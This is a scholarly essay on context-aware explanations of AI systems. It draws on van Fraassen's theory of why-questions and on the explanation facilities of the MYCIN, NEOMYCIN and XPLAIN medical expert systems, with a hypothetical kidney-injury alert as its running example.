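# Context-aware explanations of AI systems: how accounts of mechanism can mislead, and how domain knowledge can help

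## What an explanation of an AI system is asked to do

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. The need for such explanations predates the term, and MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, already had a component for explaining its advice. Explaining outputs became harder when engineers turned from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which a program adjusts thousands or billions of numbers to fit past data and nobody writes down a reason for any of them. Much of the research since then has tried to work out how such a system arrives at an output, which is a separate question from whether the explanation helps the person who has to act on that output.

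In an imagined case, a hospital runs a model that estimates, every few hours, each patient's chance of acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) over the next two days. It sends an alert when the estimate is above 20 per cent. For a woman of seventy-four, two days after a hip operation, the estimate was 9 per cent last night and is 31 per cent this morning, and the ward has put off her discharge. The engineer who maintains the model wants to know why the estimate more than tripled overnight when little in her record seems to have changed. The physician wants to know why she is in danger when the other hip patients on the ward are not, and what he can treat. The patient wants to know why she can't go home today, as the ward had promised, and what would have to happen before she can.

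A *mechanism-focused explanation* is a record of how the model reached 31 per cent, in terms of its rules, its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its internal features or the influence of its inputs. The *context of use* covers who uses the output, for which decision, with what background knowledge, and under which practical, causal and legal constraints. In a *context-aware explanation*, that context determines or limits the content. Producing one usually takes *domain knowledge*, what specialists know about the field, such as which drugs harm kidneys, how a laboratory defines a measurement and what the guidelines recommend. A *causal graph* can represent some of this knowledge, using arrows to show which variables influence which others in the world. Domain knowledge also provides the *justification* for a step, the reason it makes sense in medicine, as distinct from a record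 that the program took it.

Two kinds of explanation are common in the field. A *feature attribution* divides one prediction among the model's inputs. Of the 31 points, for example, 6 would be the estimate for an average patient, while urine output adds 15, blood creatinine (a waste product that healthy kidneys clear) adds 6, and age adds 4. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for splitting a payout among players, are a popular way to compute these shares. A *counterfactual explanation* states how the inputs would have to differ for the output to change. With a normal urine output on record, the estimate would have been 16 per cent and no alert would have gone out. Both are usually *post-hoc explanations*, which means that a separate method produces them after training without changing the model.

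*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation matches what the system computed, and *plausibility* is the degree to which it seems right to its reader. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a language model's explanation of its own answer may be very plausible but match little of the computation. The hospital ultimately wants *appropriate reliance*, which means that staff follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

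### Van Fraassen's why-questions

Philosophers of science worked on explanation long before XAI existed. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, treat 1948 as the turning point of the modern debate, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that explaining an event means deducing it from laws and prior conditions. Their account does not consider who is asking. Bas van Fraassen (1980), in *The Scientific Image*, proposed a theory in which what counts as an explanation depends partly on the asker.

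Van Fraassen borrows an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. A physician attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block, and a town planner to the tall shrubbery at the bend. All four factors belong to the same causal history, but van Fraassen denies that the answers add up to a complete explanation. The planner holds the brakes fixed and considers what a clear view would have changed, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubbery fixed and considers what better brakes would have changed, and nobody can do both at once.

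Van Fraassen treats a why-question as a triple, $Q = \langle P_k, X, R \rangle$. The topic $P_k$ is the fact the asker wants explained. The contrast class $X$ is a set of alternatives that includes the topic. The relevance relation $R$ specifies the kind of reason the asker wants, such as a preceding event, a standing condition, a motive or a function. A statement $A$ is relevant if it stands in relation $R$ to the topic and the contrast class together. A direct answer then has the form "$P_k$, in contrast to the rest of $X$, because $A$".

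The contrast class can determine whether a question has an answer. Paresis is a late complication of syphilis that only some untreated patients develop. If a mother asks why her eldest son has it when his brothers do not, "he had untreated syphilis" is a good answer. If she asks why he has it when the other members of his country club do not, and they all had untreated syphilis too, the question has no answer. Van Fraassen illustrates the relevance relation with a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies, "The switch is closed and the electricity is reaching the bulb." This mechanism-focused explanation is correct in either case, but it is impudent if the family is expecting company and just what the father needs if the two of them are rewiring the house.

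Applied to the kidney alert, the scheme separates the three requests as follows.

| Who asks | Topic | Contrast | Kind of reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | The model's estimate is 31 per cent | It stays near last night's 9 per cent | A change in the data or the software |
| Physician | This patient is at high risk | Another hip patient on the ward is | A cause he can treat |
| Patient | She is staying in hospital today | She goes home as planned | A reason she can follow, and a condition for leaving |

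The engineer is asking about a model, while the physician is asking about a body. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between asking why a system denied an applicant credit and asking why she is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists experienced in causal inference have trouble distinguishing causes inside the model from causes in the world.

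The theory also covers questions that should not be answered. A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that at least one relevant reason is true. It arises only if accepted background knowledge supports the topic over its alternatives and contradicts none of these presuppositions. Suppose a nurse removed the patient's catheter at six this morning, nobody has measured her urine since, and the software stores a missing measurement as zero. These facts answer the engineer's question. The physician's question no longer arises, because there is no longer reason to think this patient is in special danger, and he should be told so. If he receives the feature attribution instead, he learns that urine output added 15 points, which is true of the model, but he may well conclude that the patient's kidneys are failing.

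Van Fraassen's account of what makes one answer better than another is less developed. He proposes grading a reason by how probable it is, how far it shifts probability towards the topic and away from the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it redundant. He says he is less confident about this part of his account, and he leaves open which background knowledge should be used in the grading.

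There is also a practical difficulty, because people seldom state the contrast they have in mind. In *Finding Uncommon Ground*, Spillner, Zargham and colleagues imagine a household robot that puts a birthday cake out on the patio. Its owner asks why. "Because it has to stay cool" is true but doesn't help, since the owner knew that and expected to find the cake in the fridge. The useful answer is that the cake was too big to fit there. When there are more than two alternatives, the robot must either ask which one the owner expected or guess from a model of what the owner knows.

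### How AI researchers took up the idea

Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that the field should aim at understanding and should first work out what understanding is. He gives three reasons for moving away from the traditional philosophical conception of explanation. First, traditional theories require an explanation to be true, and he thinks nobody can meet this condition for a single decision of a deep neural network. Second, a novice in physics is on the way to becoming an expert, but a doctor or parole officer who consults a model will never acquire a computer scientist's knowledge of it. Third, trust is a decision to act, so it depends on a person's goals, resources and aversion to risk as well as on what she knows.

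Páez recommends a simpler stand-in for the opaque model. He compares it to a subway map, which distorts distances but must show the lines, stations and intersections correctly. The stand-in must fit the original closely enough, its makers must be open about where it stops fitting, and the intended user must be able to understand it in the time she has. He observes that no method in a large survey of the field came with a real experiment on how long people needed to reach that understanding.

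His claim that true explanations of single decisions are out of reach was easier to defend in 2019 than it is now. Researchers have since developed techniques such as circuit tracing, which follows a computation through a network's internal parts. These techniques weaken his first reason but not his second, because a diagram of circuits is of little use to a physician on a ward round.

*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (Chari, Gruen and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as an account of the system, its workings, the knowledge behind its reasoning and the specific decision, and requires this account to be "sensitive to the end-user's understanding, context, and current needs". A physician considering an unusual treatment may want to know which aspect of the patient's condition led to the recommendation and how the reasoning fits with known biology. The patient may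 need more basic information about the condition, and a hospital administrator may need to hear about possible bias. This definition is stricter than ordinary usage, since the son's reply about the porch light would not count as an explanation when guests are due. It is looser about accuracy, which it does not explicitly require and which therefore depends on what the reader takes an "account" to be.

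By the mid-2020s, many researchers took it for granted that explanations depend on context and were designing for it. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) sorts the people around a system into developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients. It then matches methods to each group, such as circuit tracing for developers and counterfactual explanations for operators and subjects. The matching is based on earlier literature and argument, and the worked example is hypothetical, so the matches are best read as proposals to test.

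Martens and colleagues hold that what makes an explanation good depends on goals, stakeholders and context, and they describe a good explanation as one that closely fits the recipient's mental model. This description is hard to reconcile with one of the harms they list, in which a doctor follows flawed advice because the explanation closely fits what he already believes. Fit with a mental model only makes an explanation plausible, so a good explanation must also be tied to the system it explains.

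### Three ways to be unrealistic

The complaint that an account of mechanism is unrealistic can mean several things, and the remedies differ.

An explanation may assume combinations of inputs that do not occur together. To estimate how much creatinine contributed to a prediction, some attribution methods replace the patient's value with another patient's and run the model again. But laboratories calculate another common input, the estimated filtration rate of the kidneys, from creatinine, age and sex. If creatinine changes and the filtration rate does not, the model is scoring a combination of values that no patient could have. Knowing how the inputs are related can prevent this error.

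A counterfactual explanation may be accurate but suggest an action nobody can take. For example, a seventy-four-year-old patient might be told, "At the age of fifty-five your estimate would have been below the threshold." The designer needs to know which inputs a person can change, in which direction, and how difficult each change would be.

An explanation may also leave out the reason the user needs, as the attribution did with the missing urine measurement. Nothing in the attribution was false, and more detail about the weights would not have helped. The decisive fact was that the nurse had removed the catheter. This was never an input, so someone has to supply it from outside the model.

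### The argument in steps

The case for context-aware explanation comes to this:

1. People who ask why a system gave an output have a particular topic, contrast and kind of reason in mind, and these vary with the context of use.
2. An accurate account of the computation does not settle which topic, contrast and kind of reason a given person has in mind.
3. Such an account can therefore be correct and still fail to answer her question. Worse, she may take it for an answer and act wrongly.
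4. Domain knowledge can supply what is missing, for example causes, definitions, feasible actions or accepted practice.
5. Designers can add this knowledge without making the explanation less faithful to the system.
6. People who receive the addition use it, and decide better for it.

When someone has to act on an AI system's output, designers should choose an explanation that is faithful to the system and suits the context of use.

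The first two premises are hard to reject for anyone who accepts something like van Fraassen's analysis, and examples are enough to support the third. The remaining premises are empirical. Premise 5 is doubtful if adding a sound medical reason to an explanation leads the reader to think the model used that reason when it didn't. Premise 6 is doubtful if physicians do no better with guidelines beside the model's output than without them. Premise 6 could easily fail even if the others hold, because busy people skip material they are given.

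### Faithfulness first

The main rival view accepts that different people ask different questions, but holds that designers should check whether an explanation is accurate before fitting it to an audience. An explanation is first a claim about the system, and readers usually cannot tell from the text whether it is true. A designer who adjusts explanations until the audience finds them helpful is therefore selecting for plausibility. If the explanations stop matching the computation, nobody will notice, least of all the users who know least about the model. Readers of an obscure explanation at least know they have not understood it, but a false one that suits them perfectly removes their reason to look further.

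In the kidney alert example, suppose the hospital adds a program that draws on medical literature to write explanations for physicians. It attributes the high estimate to the ibuprofen the patient has taken since her operation. Ibuprofen can harm the kidneys, so the physician is convinced. But the model has no input for drugs, and the estimate rose because of a false zero. He stops the ibuprofen, perhaps sensibly, but the fault in the software remains for the next patient.

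Several writers who want explanations to take account of the user concede much of this. Páez puts fidelity to the original model first among his requirements, and warns that explanations of mere input-output behaviour are prone to oversimplification and bias because designers tend to tailor them to users' preferences. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, admits that a deceptive explanation might count as useful if the only goal were to make oncologists trust a diagnosis. Kim therefore proposes that an explanation is good to the extent that its readers can answer relevant what-if questions, provided that its content is reasonably accurate about the model's inner workings and that the readers do not succeed by luck. For instance, someone who has grasped why a program labelled a bird a cardinal should be able to say that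 black wings would have made the label less likely. The test is weak on accuracy, because Kim sets no threshold for "reasonably accurate", and the example of a tolerable inaccuracy, telling a kindergartner that humans descended from apes, gives little guidance to a doctor choosing a treatment.

Martens and colleagues list unfaithfulness and irrelevance as separate faults in an explanation. A lender's explanation is unfaithful if it cites stable employment when the model never used that, and irrelevant if it lists every available feature when most made no difference to the applicant. They also note that several explanations can be correct for the same output, so whoever provides them can choose which to give, and a check for faithfulness would miss this. After a crash, the maker of a self-driving car can point to the poor road and leave out the late braking. A bank can discard every explanation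 that mentions gender and send the applicant one of the others.

This is a problem for premise 5, since a designer who picks only among faithful explanations can still mislead. It is equally a problem for the rival view, because if several explanations are faithful, the designer needs another way to choose between them, and the user's question is a better guide than the provider's interest. The rival view is therefore most defensible when it requires every candidate to be faithful before context is used to choose among them. It is unknown how often explanations in real use are unfaithful, or are faithful but still mislead. Martens and colleagues give an example of each fault and call for studies of frequency and severity.

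### What may count as relevant

On van Fraassen's theory the asker fixes the relevance relation, and Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that she could fix it any way she likes. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) set out this objection and reply to it in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*. Suppose the topic is that John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, the contrast class is his dying on other days of that year, and the relevance relation is astral influence. A true description of the planets then counts as a relevant answer. Since the same can be done with any pair of true statements, Kitcher and Salmon conclude that on van Fraassen's theory almost anything can explain almost anything.

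Lloyd and Anderson, following Alan Richardson, answer that van Fraassen's theory puts factors through two tests. Van Fraassen writes that a factor is explanatorily relevant only if it is scientifically relevant, and that context chooses only among the factors that pass this first test. Accepted science recognises no astral influence, so the theory rejects the question about Kennedy instead of answering it. One objection is that this makes relevance depend on what scientists happen to believe. Lloyd and Anderson reply that nobody has any other way to find out which relations are objective.

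The reply is good, but van Fraassen's text is less clear than the reply suggests. His formal definition of a why-question contains no such filter, and when he discusses a warped conductor in a power station, he is willing to count even witches' spells as relevant because the evaluation of answers comes later. Kitcher and Salmon therefore had some excuse for their objection. The exchange shows that the account needs a restriction from outside the asker's interests, wherever one puts it. Páez evidently doubts that it has one, since he thinks that pragmatic theories such as van Fraassen's lack "any sort of objectivity".

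For an AI system, the restriction has to take two forms, because the engineer asks about the estimate and the physician asks about the patient. A factor should count in explaining the estimate only if the model used it, and in explaining the patient's condition only if medical evidence supports it. The invented story about ibuprofen has medical support, but the model did not use it. The false zero changed the estimate but is not evidence about the patient's kidneys.

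Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, try to turn the relevance relation into an engineering requirement. The user, with help from the designer, specifies in advance what kind of explanation she wants, and the designer must then build a program that produces it or show that none can. They acknowledge the objection that van Fraassen never says what may serve as a relevance relation, and admit to deferring the problem. A specification fixed by the user beforehand would at least make it harder for a bank to pick a convenient explanation afterwards. Naik and Turán expect the approach to suit forensic, medical and scientific work, where users already have a rough idea of what an explanation should look like; chemists, for instance, have formal query languages for describing the parts of a molecule. The woman waiting to go home has no such starting point, and somebody would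 have to work out her specification with her.

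## Two medical expert systems that could report their steps but not justify them

The builders of MYCIN decided in advance what a user's "why" would mean. A group at Stanford University developed the system to advise physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Like other expert systems, it applied rules obtained from specialists. Each rule had a premise, a conclusion and a certainty factor, a number for the strength of the conclusion, with 1 meaning definite. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives Rule 009 as an example: if an organism is round and Gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test), there is evidence of strength 0.8 that it is *Neisseria*.

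The program worked by backward chaining. It started with a goal, such as identifying the organism causing an infection, and gathered every rule that drew a conclusion about that goal. To apply a rule, it had to determine whether the rule's premise was true, so each clause of the premise became a new goal with its own rules. When it needed a fact that no rule supplied, it asked the physician. It recorded a tree of the goals it pursued and the rules it tried.

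With this tree in memory, explanations were easy to produce. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective chapter from the MYCIN project, traces them to a debugging command that displayed, in the programming language LISP, the rule behind the current question. The team then wrote a program that translated the rules into English. Randall Davis, who joined the project later, turned the command into WHY, which a user could repeat to climb the tree towards the top goal, and added HOW for going back down. Scott and colleagues reasoned that printing a rule is explanation enough if the rule adequately shows why the program took an action, but this condition proved hard to meet.

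### Asking WHY three times

*Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) reproduces part of a MYCIN consultation about a patient with meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain. The program's twenty-third question is whether the patient is a compromised host, meaning someone with weak defences against infection. The physician types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed, and displays Rule 343, under which a patient who is not a compromised host is definitely not immunosuppressed. A second WHY brings up Rule 395, under which a patient who is not immunosuppressed has definitely not received corticosteroids. A third brings up Rule 543, under which the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas* if the infection is bacterial meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial and the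 patient is receiving corticosteroids.

This trace is faithful and can be useful. The physician then answers no, and MYCIN concludes that the patient has had no steroids without asking about them. A physician who hadn't thought of steroid treatment as a compromising condition could learn from the trace that answering no would also rule out steroids.

He could not learn why steroids should point to *E. coli*. MYCIN treated every WHY as a request for the rule that needed the current fact and for that rule's goal, and it printed this interpretation in brackets before each answer. In van Fraassen's terms, the program allowed for only one relevance relation. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, members of the project later found simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what information there was about the patient and what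 had come earlier in the conversation.

The order of MYCIN's questions had the same problem. The program considered alcohol before steroids because Rule 535, about alcoholism, came before Rule 543. Clancey points out that this order had no medical basis, because the team numbered the rules in the order it entered them. But within Rule 543, the clause about meningitis came before the clause about bacteria because the rule's author wanted to establish the general diagnosis before the specific one. MYCIN had no record of that reason, so a student watching the questions could not tell which ordering was deliberate.

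The certainty factors in causal rules such as this one generally mixed probability with a judgement of how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment. A physician who read 0.4 as a 40 per cent chance of *E. coli* would have misread it, and the printed rule included no explanation of what the number meant.

### The tetracycline rule

Clancey had first become suspicious because of a much simpler rule, that MYCIN should not prescribe tetracycline, an antibiotic, to a child under eight. He recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he joined the project in January 1975 and by April had written an essay asking why this rule was so hard to understand. He knew what all the words meant but not why the rule was correct.

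The rule exists because tetracycline binds in growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth. MYCIN could not print this reason because it didn't need it to give the right advice. A physician may need it, however, to decide when to break the rule. Clancey observes that tetracycline won't kill a young patient but the infection might, so the physician should sometimes accept the stained teeth. A reader can't tell from the rule alone whether the prohibited drug would be fatal.

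He gives a second example of why reasons are useful. Meningitis from the fungus *Coccidioides* once appeared in San Francisco Bay Area patients who had not been to the San Joaquin Valley, where people normally came into contact with it. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried the fungus to the Bay Area. A physician who knows how the disease reaches people can use this news immediately, but MYCIN's rules had no way to take it into account.

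The justification for the tetracycline rule does not explain its exact age limit. Clancey gives the limit as eight in his 1983 text and seven in his 1993 notes, and the reasoning about bones and teeth supports either number equally well.

Clancey found that physicians very often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or rationalised it so slowly and tentatively that they clearly had not consciously taken that step. The discoloured teeth are therefore a reason for having the rule, and a program that prints them has to present them as that. They are not a hidden step in MYCIN's computation nor, it seems, in the thinking of many of its experts. Chari and colleagues define explanation to include the knowledge behind a system's reasoning, which no record of a MYCIN consultation contained.

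A memorable reason may be false. Medical students learned that bacteria "eat" glucose, which helped them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists have since discredited this account, but Clancey still thinks it is a useful mnemonic. It may be useful to a student who only has to remember the rule. But the tetracycline reason was valuable because physicians could use it to decide when to break the rule, and a false reason is not reliable for that.

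### Strategy, structure and support

Clancey found these gaps while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. He had expected to reuse MYCIN's explanation facility and was surprised by how little it could help students. He sorts the missing knowledge into strategy, structure and support, and uses the steroids rule to illustrate all three.

Strategy is a plan for ordering goals and hypotheses, in this case by looking for factors that widen the range of possible causes. Structure consists of the classifications that connect such a plan to particular rules. For example, patients on steroids are classed as compromised hosts, and Gram-negative rods (the group that includes *E. coli*) as unusual causes of bacterial meningitis. MYCIN's rules relied on facts like these without stating them, and its knowledge base did not record that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Support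 is the justification, which here is that steroids impair the immune response and so leave the patient open to infection by bacteria that normally live in the body.

Some rules need very little support. If a rule rests on a definition, on an identifying property of an organism or on common knowledge, such as the fact that male patients are not pregnant, it is enough to point this out. Causal rules require more work, and Clancey takes the leukopenia rule as his main example. If a complete blood count is available and the white cell count is below 2.5 units, the rule suggests *E. coli* (0.75), *Pseudomonas* (0.5) and *Klebsiella* (0.5). He expands it like this:

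white cell count below 2.5 → leukopenia (a shortage of white blood cells) → immunosuppression → compromised host → infection by organisms found in the body → Gram-negative rods and Enterobacteriaceae → *E. coli*, *Pseudomonas* and *Klebsiella*

The expansion goes from a laboratory value to the general idea of a patient with weak defences, and then to particular bacteria. It explains by generalizing, whereas a chemist would normally explain a phenomenon through smaller parts and finer causes. Clancey says this is because people trying to understand such a rule first want to know what role the finding plays in an infection. "Compromised host" describes a poorly understood causal pattern, but it connects the blood count to something they already know about, a body fighting off invaders.

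He demonstrated the idea with a program that worked on MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. It relied on a script that bacterial infections tend to follow, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site of infection, reproduces and causes symptoms. For each rule, the program first set aside clauses that only prevented pointless questions, such as asking for a white cell count when nobody had taken a blood count, or that described the setting in which the rule applied. In the vast majority of rules, one clause remained, and the program restated it as a step in the script. For the rule that links alcoholism to *Diplococcus*, it printed that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, as the patient breathes in secretions, and that it makes the patient a compromised host.

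These restatements still require a good deal of background knowledge. To follow the one about alcoholism, the reader has to know that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the mouth and throat, and that it travels in the blood from the lungs to the brain's membranes. Clancey offers the program as a demonstration and reports no trial with students.

Clancey argues against having MYCIN reason directly about an organism's entry and passage, because physicians often cannot confirm those steps. They infer the organism's route from the diagnosis, then use the causal story to check that everything fits. A student who always reasoned from the full model would also be slow at ordinary cases. Clancey concludes that support knowledge has to be stored next to the diagnostic rules, even though it partly duplicates them. The justification therefore stays separate from the computation, and somebody has to keep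 the two consistent.

### Where to stop

Once a program can add causal detail, it is unclear how much to add. The tetracycline rule could become four steps: the drug binds in bone, the teeth discolour, this is an undesirable bodily change, and so the drug should not be given. But one can then ask how the drug binds, under what conditions and with which ions, until the explanation is about chemical bonding. Clancey sees no natural end to this. The causal chain doesn't determine which intermediate steps to include, so the choice must depend on the purpose of the explanation and what the reader already knows. Most people accept tooth discolouration as a sufficient explanation because they don't need to be told why black teeth are unwelcome.

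Wallis and Shortliffe (1982), in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, built a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user's prior knowledge. Users rated their own expertise from 1 to 10, and whoever built the knowledge base gave every concept a complexity score. An explanation included the concepts whose complexity lay between the user's rating and a limit two points higher. Each request for more detail raised the limit by two points. When omitting concepts left a gap, the program filled it with a broader statement, so the shortened explanation remained correct.

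In one example, a user with a rating of 3 asks how hyperparathyroidism (overactive parathyroid glands) causes kidney stones. The program answers that the condition raises the level of calcium in the blood, which causes the stones. If the user asks for more detail, the program adds the breakdown of bone and the calcium in the urine. A user with a rating of 7 who asks about the bone breakdown is told which cells and which messenger molecule are responsible. Concepts also had an importance score, and a high score could bring a step into the explanation regardless of its complexity.

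This addresses half of Clancey's answer. The rating reflects what a user knows and, roughly, how much she wants to hear, but not what she intends to do with the explanation. Two equally expert physicians would get the same chain even if one were deciding whether to operate and the other were preparing a lecture.

### What NEOMYCIN changed

In *NEOMYCIN*, Clancey and Letsinger (1981) reorganised MYCIN's knowledge for teaching. They separated the diagnostic strategy from the medical facts and wrote it as meta-rules, which are rules about how to use other rules. Under one meta-rule, the program pursues any unusual causes of its current hypothesis. If the hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the causes labelled "unusual", which include Gram-negative rods. It then finds that leukopenia is relevant, but first asks whether the patient is a compromised host, because a physician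 would ask the broader question first. MYCIN asked the same question because of how two rules happened to be linked, whereas NEOMYCIN stored the reason for asking it in a form that applied to any disease.

Clancey and Letsinger also made the program reason more like a physician, who works forward from findings and keeps a short list of hypotheses in mind. They added competing diseases so that students could learn when to consider a given infection. Clancey reports that the conversion took many hours with the people who wrote the original rules, who had to help unravel them.

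NEOMYCIN supplied strategy and structure but not support, meaning the causal models or studies that justify a system's rules. Clancey compared a number of expert systems, including NEOMYCIN, and found that none represented this support. A student could now find out why the question about compromised hosts came first, but the program still could not explain what steroids do to the immune system.

### The Digitalis Advisor's trace

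A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, which recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug. Digitalis strengthens and steadies the heartbeat, but the toxic dose is not far above the useful one, and some patients are more sensitive to it than others. The program therefore checked for conditions that increase sensitivity, such as low potassium or high calcium in the blood, and reduced the dose when it found them. It could also translate its own code, or a record of its steps for a particular patient, into English.

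In the spring of 1979, as Swartout reports in *XPLAIN* (1983), he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. He taped the sessions, and although he did no formal analysis, the transcripts suggested three kinds of question:

- Questions about method. One user wanted to know how the program had calculated its target for the amount of digitalis in the body, which was lower than the user had anticipated.
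- Requests for justification. Another asked why the program wanted a temporary reduction in the dose. Swartout answered that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis even when it isn't on the heart.
- Confusion about terms. The program asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, and the user had a patient whose kidneys were abnormal but not changing.

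The old program could answer questions about its method because its code contained the method, but not the medical reasons for it or any model of what a user might take "stable" to mean. A misunderstanding of that word is particularly hard to catch from a trace, because the program will report every later step correctly even if the user guesses wrong and enters the wrong answer.

The printed record for a patient with myxedema, a disease of the underactive thyroid, shows how little a translation of the code could help a physician. It lists four steps: the program added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Three of these steps are bookkeeping that let the program look up later why it had made a change. Only the factor of 0.67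 affects the patient, and the physician has to work out that it means cutting the dose by a third. The record gives no reason why a patient with an underactive thyroid should get less digitalis.

Swartout compares the program to a cook who can follow a recipe without knowing why it includes baking powder. The programmers used medical knowledge to write the code, but they did not include that knowledge in the program because the code ran well without it. The editors who reprinted Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, distinguish an "audit trail" from an explanation of why the procedure is valid.

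### How XPLAIN produced a justification

Swartout's remedy was to have a second program write the advisor and keep a record of its reasons. His system, XPLAIN, had five parts.

The *domain model* contained facts about the body, mainly as a causal graph, but no instructions about what to do. Low potassium, high calcium and too much digitalis each increase the heart's automaticity, the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its normal pacemaker. Increased automaticity may lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. Swartout likens the model to what medical students learn in their first two years, before they watch experienced physicians at work.

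The *domain principles* contained the instructions in general form. The principle for anticipating toxicity has a goal, a pattern and a method. The pattern is a finding that causes the same dangerous change as an excess of the drug. The method is to reduce the dose if the patient has that finding and otherwise to leave the dose unchanged. The principle does not refer to digitalis or potassium, so it would work for other drugs.

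The *automatic programmer* started with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into smaller goals. When it reached the goal of anticipating toxicity, it compared the pattern with the domain model and found that low potassium and high calcium both fitted, then wrote a dose check for each. It also had to decide what the advisor should do for a patient with both conditions. It consulted the model to see whether one condition caused the other, in which case two reductions would count the same problem twice, and whether the effects at least added up. Since the two were independent and additive, it put the checks in sequence. It also required each reduction to be a multiplication, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. For high calcium the formula was

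$$D_2 = D_1 \times C,$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the doses before and after the adjustment and $C$ is 0.8, so that a dose of 0.25 became 0.20.

The *refinement structure* was the tree of goals that the automatic programmer left behind. It recorded the principle and the facts that had produced each part of the code. The *English generator* used this tree to answer questions, stating the higher goal, then the matched pattern, then the step itself. The people who wrote the principles could also mark steps as of interest only to programmers, and the generator left these out of its answers to physicians.

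When the new advisor requests the patient's potassium level, the physician can type "why". The program replies that it is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation. Too much digitalis also increases automaticity, so the program will reduce the dose if the potassium is low. If the physician then asks why it needs the calcium level, the program gives a shorter answer that refers back to potassium. The old advisor could answer the calcium question only by saying that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium.

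XPLAIN is good evidence that designers can add domain knowledge to an explanation without making it less faithful, at least for a program like this one. The simplest alternative is to have a programmer write the explanations by hand, but she may later change the code and forget to change the text. In XPLAIN, the automatic programmer derived the code from the same causal facts that appear in the explanation. The running advisor does not consult these facts, so they explain how the code came to be there, which is what a justification should do. If the medical facts are wrong, both the advice and its justification will be wrong.

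Having to justify the program's steps also exposed an error. The old advisor treated myxedema, like low potassium and high calcium, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. When Swartout tried to fit myxedema into the domain model, it failed the test for additive effects. He went back to the medical literature and found that it does not increase the heart's sensitivity. It slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, and the program should have accounted for it when calculating excretion. The trace with the factor of 0.67 had accurately reported what the program did, but a physician could not have detected the medical mistake from it.

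### What XPLAIN still could not explain

XPLAIN could justify reducing the dose but not the size of the reduction. The automatic programmer had to get constants such as 0.8 from the developer, and the causal graph had no numbers on its arrows. A physician who wanted to know why the reduction was a fifth and not a third would still have had no answer, just as the story about teeth does not settle whether the age limit should be seven or eight. The system also could not explain its tests for independence and additivity. Swartout had regarded these as matters for programmers, but he came to think that a physician should be able to ask about additivity, since it is partly a medical question.

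Swartout also considers how the advice would be used. At eleven in the evening, the advisor might recommend giving no digitalis for three hours and then 0.25 milligrams. Following this literally would mean waking the patient at two in the morning. But digitalis stays in the body for a long time, so a few hours either way hardly matter, and a sensible physician would probably give the drug earlier. One could program the advisor to avoid sleeping hours, but Swartout worries that it would end up containing more about hospital procedure than about digitalis. He would prefer the program to report to the physician how much the timing matters. That seems right to me, at least in this case, because the ward staff know when the patient is asleep but lack the pharmacology.

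Swartout also proposed "white lies". The old advisor had cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, while the most recent version used a sliding scale. He suggested that a program could present the threshold first, because it is easier to understand, and then explain the difference. He did not implement this idea. It is an ordinary way to teach a student, but the simplified version predicts the wrong dose for a patient with slightly low potassium, and it would do harm if the physician stopped reading before the correction.

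This work received little testing. The 1979 sessions used the old advisor, which predated XPLAIN, and showed what people ask, not whether better answers help them. Swartout implemented the parts of XPLAIN that anticipate and assess toxicity, but not the parts that assess whether the drug is working, adjust later doses or model excretion. He reports no trial in which physicians used XPLAIN, so his claim that its explanations are superior depends on comparing the printed examples. That comparison is convincing but limited. On the Stanford side, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* mentions a survey of 200 physicians, which found that good explanations were their most important requirement for a consultation program. This is evidence that physicians wanted such explanations, but it does not show whether receiving them would have improved prescribing.

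### Clancey's second thoughts

Ten years after his analysis of MYCIN, Clancey still defended the distinction between strategy, structure and support, but he no longer thought of a justification as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. He now called it a design rationale, meaning an explanation of what was wrong with the previous version of a model, given how people had used it, and why the new version is better. Different circumstances could yield any number of arguments for or against the same rule.

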